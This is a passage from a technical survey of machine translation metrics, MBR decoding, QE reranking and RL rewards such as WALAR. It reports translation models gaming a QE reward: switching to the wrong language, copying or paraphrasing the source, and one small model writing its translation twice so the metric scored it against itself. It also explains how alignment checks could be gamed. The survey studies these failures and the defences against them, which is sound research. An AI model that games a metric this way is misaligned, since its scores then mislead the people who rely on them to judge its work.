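Ranks are unnecessary because all the versions use the same scale. For translation, the researchers trained eight copies of COMET on the same WMT ratings with different random seeds. For summarization and image captioning, they did the same with BERTScore, which compares texts using a language model's internal representations.

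The gains were small. With 64 pseudo-references, going from one copy to eight raised COMET from 85.9 to 86.1 on English–German and from 87.5 to 87.6 on English–Russian. The largest improvement across the six datasets was 0.4 points, on one summarization set and one captioning set. Gains of this size are about what the variance formula predicts for copies that share an architecture and all their training ratings. With a correlation of 0.95, eight metrics would raise the quality gain in the selection model only from 1.84 to 1.86.

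It is also unclear whether the extra copies are the best use of the computation. Eight copies with 8 pseudo-references need as many metric calls as one copy with 64. In the published results, the two options score about the same for translation (86.0 against 85.9 on English–German, 87.5 each on English–Russian), but the single copy scores much higher on the captioning set NoCaps (48.6 against 45.7).

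The experiments provide little evidence about exploitation because the final score came from the same kind of metric as the utility. The researchers used the metric's score against a human reference where the theory calls for a human rating. An error shared by all eight copies and the metric used for the final score would therefore go undetected. The human evaluation by Kovacs and colleagues, where the metrics differed in design as well as random seed, is stronger evidence that diversity helps.

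### What an ensemble costs

With $N$ candidates that also serve as pseudo-references, an ensemble of $K_q$ QE metrics and $K_r$ reference-based metrics needs

$$K_q N + K_r N^2$$

calls per source sentence. If a filter keeps $M$ candidates and these are also the only remaining pseudo-references, the two-step method needs $K_q N + K_r M^2$.

The published pseudocode covers only the rank rules, so it does not show which pseudo-references remain after filtering. Kovacs and colleagues write that they run MBR decoding on the candidates that pass the filter, and they define MBR decoding as using the candidates as pseudo-references. This suggests that the discarded samples are not used as pseudo-references either. Their statement that the two-step ensembles need less computation than ordinary MBR decoding with one metric, which takes $128^2 = 16{,}384$ calls, also supports this reading. The mixed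 two-step version would take 4,224 calls with 32 pseudo-references but 16,512 with all 128, slightly more than ordinary decoding with one metric.

On that reading, the costs for a language pair without regional metrics are:

| Decoding | QE calls | Reference-based calls | Total | MQM, six pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QE reranking with MetricX-QE | 128 | 0 | 128 | 1.77 |
| MBR with MetricX | 0 | 16,384 | 16,384 | 1.59 |
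| Five-metric ensemble | 128 | 65,536 | 65,664 | 1.28 |
| Ten-metric ensemble | 256 | 131,072 | 131,328 | 1.27 |
| Two-step, mixed metrics | 128 | 4,096 | 4,224 | 1.27 |

The mixed two-step ensemble matches the quality of the ten-metric ensemble with about a thirtieth of the calls, and it needs only a quarter as many as MetricX alone. The number of calls is only a rough measure of compute, though. Half of the calls in the ten-metric ensemble are to lexical metrics, which take almost no compute. COMET encodes each text separately, so a program can encode the 128 samples once and reuse the results, whereas MetricX has to process every pair from scratch. Larger models also need more memory, and XCOMET-XXL and CometKiwi23-XXL needed a GPU with 80 gigabytes.

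A tighter filter saves more computation but gives the QE metric more influence. When the mixed two-step method kept 4 candidates instead of 64, its MetricX-QE error score improved from 0.668 to 0.450, but BLEURT fell from 79.8 to 77.4 and chrF from 55.9 to 51.5. If it keeps only one candidate, the method is the same as QE reranking, which raters liked least of the automatic methods in the table. Raters judged the two-step method only with 32 candidates kept, so the best cutoff is unknown.

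Ensembles also leave fewer metrics for evaluation, since a metric in the utility can no longer serve as an off-target check. After the ten-metric ensemble, the study had only xCOMET models and the newer CometKiwi models left, all related to metrics already in the ensemble. Evaluation therefore depends more on human raters as an ensemble includes more metrics.

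## Adding lexical, word-alignment and language checks to a neural metric

Averaging neural metrics does not remove the errors they share. Another option is to pair one neural metric with simple checks that make different errors. Lexical overlap with a reference drops when a translation gets a name or number wrong, even if the sentence reads well. Word alignment, which matches source words to their counterparts in the translation, can reveal omissions and additions. A language identifier can tell whether a translation meant to be in Spanish is in Portuguese. A bad translation can pass all three checks, so none of them can measure quality alone, but each is useful if it catches a kind of error that the neural metric tends to miss.

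The rank ensembles included lexical metrics as separate members. The methods below instead build lexical, word-alignment or language checks into the neural metric, add them to a training reward, or let them override the neural score.

### Three ways to add overlap to COMET

Glushkova, Zerva and Martins (2023), in *BLEU Meets COMET*, compared three ways of giving COMET lexical information, all of which need a reference.

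The simplest way to add lexical checks to COMET is to take a weighted average of COMET, BLEU and chrF, after putting them on a common scale. The average agreed best with MQM ratings from 2021 when the weights were 0.025 for BLEU, 0.045 for chrF and 0.930 for COMET. The selection model would lead us to expect roughly such uneven weights, since the best weight for a metric with independent errors is inversely proportional to its error variance. But with a weight of 0.025, BLEU can do little more than decide between translations whose scores are otherwise nearly tied.

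The second method feeds the BLEU and chrF scores into COMET's network as extra inputs, so that training can determine when they matter. The third uses word-level tags. An edit-distance algorithm finds the smallest set of changes that would turn the translation into the reference. Word pieces that would have to change are tagged BAD, and the rest are tagged OK. If the reference has a train leaving at 9:14 and the translation has 9:40, the tags mark the error in the time. A valid synonym is also tagged BAD, so the network has to learn from human ratings which mismatches matter.

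For comparison, the researchers retrained COMET without lexical inputs, using data in which 40% of the examples were artificially altered, mainly in names and numbers.

They measured how well every version agreed with MQM ratings from 2022, then tested it on two datasets, DEMETR and ACES. DEMETR has 31,000 English translations, each paired with a copy that contains one deliberate mistake. ACES has 36,476 examples in 146 language pairs, and in each example the metric should score the better of two translations higher. ACES results are the share of examples ranked correctly minus the share ranked incorrectly, so random guessing would score about 0. The ACES total is a weighted sum over ten error categories.

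| Metric | Correlation with MQM | DEMETR accuracy (%) | ACES omissions | ACES wrong language | ACES total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.150 | 78.5 | 0.427 | 0.659 | −2.9 |
| chrF | 0.176 | 87.2 | 0.784 | 0.693 | 3.2 |
| COMET | 0.321 | 93.7 | 0.704 | 0.071 | 9.8 |
| Weighted average | 0.317 | 95.1 | 0.828 | 0.052 | 9.8 |
| COMET with BLEU and chrF inputs | 0.323 | 95.6 | 0.724 | 0.185 | 7.9 |
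| COMET with word-level tags | 0.334 | 96.2 | 0.666 | 0.087 | 10.3 |
| COMET with altered training data | 0.322 | 93.7 | 0.706 | 0.159 | 11.7 |

On DEMETR, the tags removed about 40% of COMET's mistakes. Most of that improvement came from minor translation errors, where accuracy rose from 92.2% to 96.4%, while for critical errors it rose only from 95.8% to 96.5%. DEMETR probably suits lexical signals, because the mistakes deliberately added to its translations usually move them further from the reference.

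These additions do less well on the ACES challenge set. In its undertranslation category, BLEU scored the worse translation higher in about 93% of pairs, presumably because the worse translation kept the reference's wording while the better one paraphrased it. COMET picked up some of this weakness when it received BLEU and chrF as inputs. Its score in that category fell from 0.08 to −0.18, and its ACES total fell from 9.8 to 7.9. Adding word-level tags raised the total slightly but made COMET worse at detecting omissions, possibly because the tags attach to words in the translation and a missing word leaves nothing to tag.

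The wrong-language column is the most relevant to exploitation. chrF did well there and COMET barely beat chance, yet none of the three combinations got above 0.185. The information was available to the network, but the WMT training data contains few translations into the wrong language, so the network probably never learned to use the lexical scores to detect them. Glushkova and colleagues give a similar explanation for why plain lexical metrics beat neural ones in such categories. This is a good reason to enforce some checks by rule.

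The checks caused almost no loss of ordinary accuracy. The tags improved the correlation with MQM in 9 of 12 combinations of language pair and text type, and only the weighted average fell below plain COMET overall. But this 2023 study scored fixed translations, and no system was optimized against the modified metrics, so its results on error detection may not carry over to outputs that an optimizer has selected. Later researchers have put similar checks directly into training rewards.

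### BLEU and a script check in the reward

*MT-R1-Zero* (2025) defines a mixed reward that adds BLEU to COMETKiwi. In *Translation with Thought*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a model on COMET-family scores alone, and the reward rose while BLEU fell rapidly. They attribute this to vague paraphrases and words copied from the source. When they then used the sum of BLEU and COMET as the reward, both scores rose together.

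The second result is weaker than it looks because BLEU was part of the reward, so its rise doesn't show improvement beyond what the training targeted, and the remaining quality metric, COMETKiwi, is closely related to COMET. The models that improved on both had also already been fine-tuned on about 7,000 worked examples.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax*, reached the opposite conclusion about BLEU. They trained a model on Tibetan–Chinese translation. Their reward combined embedding similarity (how close the output's vector representation is to the reference's) with a rule that checks which script the characters belong to. The trained model reached a similarity of 0.716, and adding BLEU to the reward lowered this to 0.618. They argue that rewarding word overlap with the reference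 discourages valid paraphrases. That may be right, but they measured the results by embedding similarity, which favours a reward built on it. Both teams judged BLEU's contribution largely with scores from their own rewards, so the disagreement remains open.

The evidence for the script check is stronger, because its effect is so large that it is hard to attribute to the choice of evaluation metric. When the reward included BLEU and embedding similarity but no script check, similarity fell to 0.231 and the model often mixed Tibetan and Chinese in one output.

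High similarity could still outweigh the language rule, because Zhang and colleagues gave similarity a weight of 1.5 and consistent language a weight of 1.0. A mixed-language output with perfect similarity would score 1.5, the same as a consistent-language output with a similarity of one third on their rescaled measure. A script check also can't distinguish languages that share an alphabet.

### Failures under a QE reward alone

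References are scarce for most of the world's languages, which rules out overlap as a check. In *Mending the Holes*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) studied this case by training translation models with reinforcement learning on source-language text only, using MetricX-24 in QE mode as the reward. They express its score on a scale from −25 to 0, where 0 is best. Although MetricX-24's training had included synthetic negatives, its score was still easy to exploit.

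The most common failure was output in the wrong language. For LLaMAX3-8B-Alpaca, an open model that covers about 100 languages, the rate rose from 7.7% to 92.4% after training on the QE score alone. Some models also learned to copy or paraphrase the source instead of translating it. In one English–Chinese example about the founder of the doorbell company Ring, MetricX gave −3.70 to a Chinese version with invented details about the business and −3.59 to a Japanese translation. An English paraphrase of the source got −0.66, the best score of the three.

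Over-translations, which add content, also scored well. A French sentence said that employees must follow their superiors' instructions without question. A German version added that they may not arbitrarily change the instructions or refuse to carry them out, and MetricX gave it an almost perfect score of −0.29. Other outputs left out essential information.

MetricX and xCOMET receive their texts joined into a single input, with or without a reference. A small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, learned to supply its own reference by writing its translation twice. The metric treated the second copy as a human reference and returned a high score because the translation matched it exactly. In a preliminary experiment, the model did this in every output. The larger models, Qwen3-8B and LLaMAX3-8B-Alpaca, did not.

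### The WALAR reward

WALAR, the training method that Liu and colleagues propose, adds an alignment score and a language check to MetricX.

The alignment score has a precedent in *Word Alignment as Preference for Machine Translation* (Wu, Nagata and colleagues, 2024), which measured coverage, the percentage of source words that align with at least one word of the translation. Translations that human annotators had marked as full hallucinations or omissions tended to have extremely low coverage. The researchers then trained a model to prefer high-coverage translations. With GPT-4 as the judge, hallucinations and omissions decreased. On overall quality, BLEU rose slightly but COMET fell. Coverage also doesn't penalize invented words added to a translation.

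WALAR's score counts both sides. An embedding model turns every word of the source and the translation into a vector. Two words form an aligned pair if their similarity passes a threshold in both directions. With $a$ aligned pairs, $m$ source words and $n$ words in the translation, precision is $P = a/n$ and recall is $R = a/m$. Omissions lower recall and additions lower precision. The score is their harmonic mean, which simplifies neatly:

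$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2a}{m+n}.$$

The language check uses GlotLID, an identifier that supports over 1,600 languages. The full reward is

$$r = \begin{cases} -25 & \text{if the language is wrong,} \\ \text{MetricX} + 20 \, F_1 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Suppose a source sentence has 20 words, and the model samples these four outputs. All the numbers are invented, and every word aligns at most once:

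| Output | MetricX | Words | Aligned pairs | $F_1$ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete translation | −2.0 | 20 | 18 | 0.90 | 16.0 |
| Second half missing | −1.5 | 10 | 9 | 0.60 | 10.5 |
| Complete, plus ten invented words | −1.5 | 30 | 18 | 0.72 | 12.9 |
| Complete, wrong language | −1.0 | 20 | 18 | not used | −25.0 |

For the translation that drops half the source, precision is 9/10 and recall is 9/20, so $F_1$ is 0.60 and the alignment term contributes 12 points, compared with 18 for the complete translation. MetricX alone would have ranked the complete translation last. But the complete translation is only 2 points below the maximum MetricX score, so the half translation can lead by at most 2 points on MetricX, which is less than the 6 points it loses on alignment.

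WALAR's large penalty for output in the wrong language can cause training to slightly encourage incomplete translations. WALAR uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples eight outputs per sentence and normalizes each reward by subtracting the group's average and dividing by its standard deviation. Outputs with a positive normalized reward become more probable. If four outputs are complete (16.0) and four are missing half the sentence (10.5), their normalized rewards are +1 and −1, so training favors only the complete translations. If one of the incomplete translations is replaced by a wrong-language output at −25, the group's average falls to 8.8. The normalized rewards become about +0.55 for the complete translations, +0.13 for the incomplete ones and −2.6 for the wrong-language output, so the incomplete translations also become slightly more probable. This presumably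 matters most for languages the model can't yet write reliably.

### Gains over 1,414 directions

Liu and colleagues trained three models this way, with a weak KL penalty, on 254,000 sentences covering 1,016 translation directions, and evaluated the models on 1,414 directions from the FLORES-101 benchmark. In the evaluation, every metric used human references, except that outputs in the wrong language automatically got the lowest possible neural score. The lexical metric was spBLEU, a version of BLEU that uses one fixed set of word pieces for all languages.

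| Model | spBLEU | xCOMET | MetricX (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 13.75 | 54.06 | −11.79 |
| with WALAR | 14.25 | 57.90 | −10.42 |
| TranslateGemma-4B | 16.01 | 63.16 | −8.32 |
| with WALAR | 16.97 | 66.14 | −6.75 |
| LLaMAX3-8B-Alpaca | 17.27 | 64.97 | −7.42 |
| with WALAR | 19.49 | 71.34 | −5.40 |

The average score for LLaMAX3-8B-Alpaca, as judged by Gemini 3 Flash with access to the references, rose from 57.25 to 67.03 out of 100. Part of this gain comes from the language rule. The share of outputs in the wrong language, which had each scored 0, fell by about 3 percentage points, and this probably explains about 2 of the 10 points. The rest is a broader improvement in the translations, as measured by Gemini.

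The human evaluation also favored WALAR. Native speakers compared translations from LLaMAX3-8B-Alpaca before and after WALAR without knowing which was which. For Azerbaijani–Portuguese, they preferred the WALAR version in 42% of cases and the original in 24%, and called 34% ties. For English–Kannada, the figures were 51%, 10% and 39%. The evaluation covered only two of 1,414 directions, and the raters never saw outputs from the simpler rewards, so the results support WALAR as a whole but can't show which check is responsible for the improvement.

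There are also signs that some exploitation remains. A baseline that sampled 32 translations per sentence and fine-tuned the model on the one with the highest WALAR reward achieved 70% of WALAR's spBLEU gain but only 36% of its xCOMET gain. Reinforcement learning, which optimizes the reward harder, therefore added proportionally more on xCOMET, a neural metric related to the reward, than on spBLEU. Real improvements that spBLEU misses could produce the same pattern, though. NLLB-200-1.3B, a much smaller dedicated translation model, was level with the best WALAR model on xCOMET (71.24) and well ahead on spBLEU (24.32).

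### Which parts of the reward matter

The ablation trained LLaMAX3-8B-Alpaca with parts of the reward removed. These are the results for translation into the seven languages the study focused on, with average output lengths from a separate analysis:

| Reward | spBLEU | xCOMET | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 18.81 | 69.46 | 83.0 |
| MetricX only | 3.27 | 0.13 | 40.0 |
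| MetricX and language check | 13.71 | 72.95 | 79.1 |
| Full WALAR | 20.87 | 72.43 | 65.2 |

The human references averaged 62.0 tokens. (The length for MetricX alone is hard to interpret, since most of those outputs were in another language, and token counts vary by language.)

The language check prevents the collapse, but without alignment the model still scores 5 spBLEU points lower than with no training at all. xCOMET scored the version without alignment highest, even though its outputs were far longer than the references. Neural metrics alone would have made the alignment term look slightly harmful.

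The researchers also varied the weight of the alignment term on validation data:

| Alignment weight | spBLEU | xCOMET | MetricX |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.88 | 73.58 | −4.38 |
| 5 | 18.32 | 73.99 | −4.82 |
| 10 | 19.21 | 73.44 | −5.17 |
| 15 | 19.55 | 72.85 | −5.15 |
| 20 | 19.71 | 72.53 | −5.27 |
| 25 | 16.66 | 71.09 | −5.35 |

A weight of 5 gives about 80% of the improvement in spBLEU and the best xCOMET score. Liu and colleagues chose 20 because they trusted spBLEU more than neural metrics, which they considered open to over-optimization and less reliable for low-resource languages. That is reasonable, but the extra 1.4 points of spBLEU might reflect more literal wording as well as better translation, and no raters compared translations produced with the different weights. The sharp drop at 25 is also a concern because 20 is right next to it.

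### Costs, and how to game the checks

WALAR's extra models run only during training, so they don't slow translation afterwards. The reward needs no reference translations, but choosing the alignment weight and initially filtering for translation directions of moderate difficulty both required them. Skipping the filter lowered spBLEU only slightly, from 20.87 to 20.73.

Language coverage is a bigger limitation. Alignment needs text divided into words, so the researchers dropped target languages written without spaces, except Chinese, for which they had a separate tool. They also dropped languages that MetricX doesn't support. For the remaining languages, identification errors matter a lot, because a correct translation gets −25 if GlotLID misidentifies its language.

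A model can easily game word alignment by leaving source words untranslated. A copied word matches the source almost perfectly, so it raises $F_1$ while making the translation worse. In preliminary experiments, GlotLID alone did not reliably identify outputs that mixed copied words with the target language. Liu and colleagues therefore added MaskLID, which finds passages in a second language, and removed those passages before computing alignment. Wu and colleagues had addressed the same problem in 2024 with a BLEU filter that discarded preferred translations resembling copies of the source. Masking could also remove alignment credit for a brand name that should stay in its original form.

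The formula could also be exploited because it counts pairs, and its definition allows one word to belong to several. A vague word that resembles much of the source could therefore earn too much credit, although none of the reported failures took this form.

Literal translation is harder to guard against. "It is raining ropes" has a match for every word of "Il pleut des cordes", while "It is pouring with rain" leaves "cordes" without an obvious match, so the worse translation probably gets the higher $F_1$. When Wu and colleagues used coverage to choose between translations by ChatGPT, DeepL and people, most of the translations they preferred came from ChatGPT, and they rejected a large share of the human ones. They take this as evidence that human translations can be poor, but we would also expect this result if human translators rephrase more freely than machines do.

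## Scoring against sampled translations or against the source alone

Word alignment and QE metrics compare a translation with its source, and they miss different errors than MBR decoding does, which compares the translation with other samples from the same model. With a utility such as MetricX, MBR decoding ignores the source.

In MBR decoding, a candidate scores well if it resembles the other samples. An odd output that the model produced only once gets low utility from nearly every comparison. If the model tends to make a particular mistake, however, many samples contain it, and each raises the utility of the others. QE reranking can reject such a mistake however common it is, because the mistake conflicts with the source. But it ignores how often the model produced an output, so one that appears only once among the $N$ samples wins if the metric overrates it. Training removes even the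 restriction to $N$ samples, which is how models trained with a QE reward came to copy the source.

The difference is smaller for COMET, which takes the source as input along with the reference. MBR decoding with COMET therefore has some chance of detecting an error that the sampled translations share.

### A false friend and an invented condition

The German sentence "Er kommt eventuell morgen" means "He may come tomorrow", but "eventuell" looks like the English "eventually". Suppose a model samples A, "He may come tomorrow"; B, "He will eventually come tomorrow"; C, "He'll come tomorrow eventually"; and D, "He may come tomorrow if the weather is good". All the scores below are invented:

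| Candidate | against A | against B | against C | against D | Average utility | QE score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| B (false friend) | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.45 | **0.75** | 0.55 |
| C (false friend) | 0.55 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| D (invented condition) | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.63 | **0.90** |

MBR decoding outputs B because B and C score well against each other. The QE metric gives both low scores but overrates D, which MBR decoding ranks last, so QE reranking outputs D. If the model had not sampled D, QE reranking would have output A, the correct translation, and MBR decoding would still have output B. If B and C had been sound paraphrases of A, MBR decoding would have output a correct translation and QE reranking would still have output D.

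Combining the two scores barely helps here. Averaging them selects A (0.775, against 0.763 for D), but averaging the ranks selects B. Filtering with QE first and keeping the best two removes the false friend, but also removes half of the pseudo-references. If MBR decoding then compares A and D only with each other, they tie.

An error doesn't have to be in most of the samples to win. Let $p$ be the share of samples that contain it, $a_e$ the average utility between two samples with the error, $a_c$ the average between two correct ones, and $b$ the average between one of each. With many samples, the error wins when $p\,a_e + (1-p)\,b > (1-p)\,a_c + p\,b$, which rearranges to

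$$p > \frac{a_c - b}{(a_c - b) + (a_e - b)}.$$

If both groups are equally uniform, the threshold is one half. But correct translations may vary more in wording than incorrect ones. With $a_c = 0.75$, $a_e = 0.95$ and $b = 0.55$, the threshold falls to one third of the samples. Drawing more samples doesn't help, because it only makes the estimate of $p$ more precise.

### Length, word frequency and copies

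Müller and Sennrich (2021), in *Understanding the Properties of Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding in Neural Machine Translation*, tested the favourable half of this argument. They expected MBR decoding to avoid bad outputs that are probable but unlike the other probable outputs, such as copies of the source, hallucinations (fluent text unrelated to the source) and translations that are much too short. They used up to 100 samples per sentence, and their utilities were BLEU, chrF and METEOR, which all measure lexical overlap.

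To test the effect of copies, the researchers replaced part of the training data with sentence pairs whose "translation" was the source itself. When about 10% of the pairs were copies, beam search copied the source in about half of its outputs, and MBR decoding did so in fewer than 10%. With 5% to 25% copies, MBR decoding scored more than 10 BLEU higher than beam search on Arabic–German. The threshold formula suggests that this protection has a limit. Copies of one source are all identical, so $a_e = 1$. If chrF is around 0.4 between two translations and 0.1 between a translation and a copy (plausible guesses, not measurements), MBR decoding starts to select copies when they make up a quarter of the samples.

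The advantage on unfamiliar text was smaller. With a German–English model trained on medical text, MBR decoding beat beam search in two of four other domains, and it produced fewer hallucinations. On familiar text, MBR decoding approached beam search as the number of samples grew but did not overtake it.

MBR decoding also took on the biases of its utility. Azerbaijani–English references averaged 15.5 tokens. Outputs averaged 13.0 tokens when the utility was a version of chrF that mostly penalizes text absent from the reference, and 15.9 with a version that mostly penalizes omissions. Müller and Sennrich tried to cancel the bias by scoring each pair of samples in both directions and taking the harmonic mean, but the outputs were still too short, at 14.2 tokens.

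Common words were overrepresented too, though less than in beam search. Comparing candidates with samples is part of the cause, because a rare word appears in few samples, so a candidate that uses it matches few pseudo-references even when it is the right word. Müller and Sennrich attribute this to surface matching. A neural utility that recognizes synonyms should reduce the problem, but they did not test one.

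The example of the order that was supposedly not in stock illustrates the argument's unfavourable side, because Kovacs and colleagues attribute such choices to errors that many pseudo-references share.

### Four ways of ranking the same model's outputs

Fernandes, Farinhas and colleagues (2022), in *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation*, compared QE reranking and MBR decoding directly, along with two combinations:

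- Fixed reranking is QE reranking with a single metric, in the human evaluation COMET-QE, an early QE version of COMET.
- Tuned reranking maximizes a weighted sum of four QE metrics and the translation model's log-likelihood. An optimizer sets the five weights on validation data so that the selected translations score well on a reference-based metric.
- MBR decoding uses COMET as the utility.
- Two-stage decoding keeps the best candidates from the tuned reranker and runs MBR decoding on those.

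The researchers used two large translation models, for English–German and English–Russian, and two small ones trained on about 200,000 sentence pairs each. The rerankers chose from 200 candidates and MBR decoding from 50. Professional translators rated 300 sentences per language pair from 1 to 5, and annotators marked MQM errors in the large models' output. Higher MQM scores are better here, unlike elsewhere.

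| Decoding | COMET, En–De | Rating, En–De | MQM, En–De | COMET, En–Ru | Rating, En–Ru | MQM, En–Ru |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 0.580 | 4.28 | 95.66 | 0.536 | 3.62 | 79.78 |
| Fixed reranking | 0.601 | 4.19 | 93.47 | 0.621 | 3.25 | 76.25 |
| Tuned reranking | 0.628 | 4.33 | 96.20 | 0.644 | 3.65 | 85.97 |
| MBR decoding | 0.636 | 4.27 | 94.38 | 0.624 | 3.66 | 83.65 |
| Two-stage | 0.642 | 4.30 | 95.44 | 0.674 | 3.72 | 86.78 |

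Fixed reranking raised COMET and lowered the human rating on all four language pairs, though the rating fell by only 0.01 on the small English–German model. The most striking case was English–Russian, where fixed reranking and MBR decoding had almost the same COMET score but their human ratings differed by 0.41. There were 49 critical errors under beam search, 80 under fixed reranking and 40 under MBR decoding. The problem was partly visible in BLEU, which was 23.9 for beam search, 20.3 for fixed reranking and 23.7 for MBR decoding.

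Individual samples are usually worse than the beam search output, so COMET-QE could have selected better-than-average samples and still scored below beam search.

Tuned reranking did much better with the same kind of information. It had the best MQM score on English–German and nearly the best on English–Russian, where its improvement over beam search was statistically significant. On both small models, raters significantly preferred it to beam search. Tuned reranking presumably did better partly because its four QE metrics don't all make the same errors. Unlike plain QE reranking, it also includes a likelihood term, which favors outputs to which the model assigns high probability. The published comparison has no version without that term, so its effect can't be separated from the effect of combining metrics.

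It probably also matters that COMET affects only five weights in the tuned reranker. These weights are the same for every sentence, so the reranker has little room to learn which individual sentences COMET overrates. Fernandes and colleagues found that optimizing neural metrics generally made them unreliable for ranking the systems, except with the tuned reranker.

On English–German with the large model, none of the methods was significantly better than beam search. The tuned and two-stage methods made fewer formality errors than beam search but more word-choice errors. The large gains came on English–Russian, where beam search was weaker and these two methods made about half as many word-choice errors as it did.

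More recent work applies QE during the search rather than to finished candidates. *Quality-Aware Decoding* (2025) adapts a second translation model to predict the quality of partial translations and incorporates its score into decoding. Such a system can reach outputs that ordinary sampling would rarely produce, so an error in the QE model could do more damage than it would in reranking.

### Paraphrasing the source

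MBR decoding averages over many pseudo-references, whereas QE reranking relies on one comparison with one source. Lyu, Kamigaito and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Power of Source*, gave QE the same kind of average. Their source-based MBR decoding produces other sentences in the source language with the same meaning and scores every candidate against all of them with a QE metric $q$:

$$\hat{h} = \arg\max_{h \in H} \; \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} q(x_k, h).$$

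With $K = 1$ and the original source, this is ordinary QE reranking. The main version uses the original plus 16 paraphrases from a T5 language model fine-tuned for the purpose.

The researchers used COMETKiwi for QE and COMET for MBR decoding. These are their results for TowerInstruct-13B, a language model specialized for translation, with 128 candidates per sentence from epsilon sampling:

| Decoding | BLEU, En–De | xCOMET, En–De | MetricX, En–De | BLEU, En–Ru | xCOMET, En–Ru | MetricX, En–Ru |
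|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 39.75 | 87.11 | 2.47 | 29.46 | 89.51 | 3.00 |
| Most probable sample | 32.64 | 86.43 | 3.22 | 29.61 | 89.68 | 2.97 |
| QE reranking | 29.40 | 88.76 | 2.56 | 22.35 | 91.67 | 2.34 |
| MBR, 128 pseudo-references | 29.84 | 89.19 | 2.46 | 25.90 | 91.33 | 2.35 |
| MBR, 17 chosen by QE | 31.93 | 88.83 | 2.60 | 28.94 | 91.54 | 2.40 |
| Source-based MBR | 27.19 | 89.47 | 2.44 | 21.26 | 92.12 | 2.20 |

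(MetricX is an error score here, so lower is better.)

Source-based MBR decoding had the best xCOMET and MetricX scores on both language pairs, but the lowest BLEU. On English–German, it scored more than 12 BLEU points below beam search and improved MetricX by only 0.03. Much of the BLEU loss came from sampling, since even the most probable sample was 7 points below beam search. On English–Russian, sampling did not lower BLEU, but source-based MBR still scored 8 points below beam search, while improving MetricX by 0.80. The study had no human evaluation, so it does not show whether people would prefer the source-based MBR translations.

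The QE metric's error on a candidate can be written as $c(h) + d(x_k, h)$, where $c$ is the same for every source and $d$ depends on how the source is phrased. Averaging over paraphrases shrinks $d$ but leaves $c$ unchanged. If the metric overrates a certain style of output, it will do so for every paraphrase. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge the extreme case, a "universal translation" that scores well whatever the source, and say that their method may make it more likely.

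There is evidence that the average reduces $d$. As the number of sources rose from 1 to 17 with one of the conventional models, the selected translations' average QE score against the original source fell from 81.28 to 80.54. Two metrics that the decoder had not optimized improved slightly, xCOMET from 86.48 to 86.73 and MetricX from 3.22 to 3.09. However, those metrics share training data with COMETKiwi, so a shared error in $c$ could contribute to the improvement.

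A second version makes the extra sources by back-translation: the system translates the source, then translates its own output back in several ways. With the conventional models, this did worse than plain QE reranking. The researchers suspected that the back-translations were too similar to one another, but a search method designed for more variety barely helped (xCOMET rose from 86.17 to 86.19, still below the 86.48 of QE reranking). Another possible cause is an error in the first translation. If "eventuell" has become "eventually", the back-translations will probably use "schließlich", meaning "in the end", and a QE metric that scores accurately against them will favor the false friend. This should affect weak models most, and the results fit that pattern. For an English–German model trained on only 440,000 sentence pairs, back-translation lowered xCOMET from 65.63 under QE reranking to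 63.77, while for TowerInstruct it raised the score slightly, from 88.76 to 89.04.

A simpler hybrid in the table may deserve more attention. QE picks 17 of the 128 samples as pseudo-references, and MBR decoding then chooses among all 128 candidates. On English–Russian, this recovered most of the BLEU lost by QE reranking, with nearly the same xCOMET and MetricX scores. If QE penalizes the false friend, it can keep that error out of the pseudo-references, and an odd output that QE overrates still has to resemble the other pseudo-references to be chosen.

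### A QE metric made from pseudo-references

The borrowing also works in the other direction. Naskar, Deutsch and Freitag (2023), in *Quality Estimation using Minimum Bayes Risk*, turned the MBR score into a QE metric. To score a translation $h$ from any system, a separate translation system samples a set $\hat{R}$ of 256 pseudo-references from the source, and the metric is the average utility against them:

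$$\text{MBR-QE}(h) = \frac{1}{|\hat{R}|} \sum_{\hat{r} \in \hat{R}} u(h, \hat{r}).$$

The utility never reads the source. All the information about it comes through the second system's translations.

On WMT 2022 data, scoring with MetricX against sampled pseudo-references agreed with human rankings of translations of the same sentence better than COMETKiwi did (59.8% against 57.2% on English–German, 53.1% against 50.9% on Chinese–English). MetricX with real human references reached 60.5% and 54.4%. COMETKiwi did better on one measure, the linear correlation with individual ratings on Chinese–English. Using 64 pseudo-references instead of 256 made almost no difference. MetricX-25 now works as a QE metric itself, so developers no longer need pseudo-references to use MetricX for QE.

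A separate system may still be useful as a safeguard. In ordinary MBR decoding, the model that made the mistake also supplies the pseudo-references. A different system might translate "eventuell" correctly, and its pseudo-references would then no longer support B and C. Naskar and colleagues recommend that the second system be better than the ones it judges, and they warn that the score inherits any bias in the utility. Two systems trained on similar data could also make the same mistake. The study scored fixed translations and did not optimize against the new metric, so the protection a second system gives has not yet been measured.

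### Is QE easier to exploit?

A clean test would use the same metric to choose from the same candidates, once with a reference and once without, and then have people rate the selected translations. Metrics such as xCOMET and MetricX-25 can score both ways, but no published study appears to have run this test.

The two closest comparisons favour MBR decoding. In the 2022 study, raters preferred MBR decoding with COMET to reranking with COMET-QE on all four language pairs. But the reranker had four times as many candidates, which in the selection model raises overstatement by about 22% even when the metrics are equally good. Kovacs and colleagues' comparison of MetricX with MetricX-QE is fairer because both methods had the same number of candidates, though it used only one translation model.

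In both cases the QE metric was also a different trained model, and probably a less accurate one. For the 2022 COMET metrics, agreement with human rankings on English–German was 59.4% with a reference and 57.2% without. In the selection model, lower accuracy alone would produce this result, even if QE had no special weakness. There is therefore moderate evidence that the QE metrics available from 2022 to 2024 were riskier to maximize than their reference-based counterparts, but only weak evidence that this is because they read only the source. In the 2025 study, QE reranking and MBR decoding each had better automatic scores on some language pairs, so those scores don't settle the question.

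### Linear and quadratic costs

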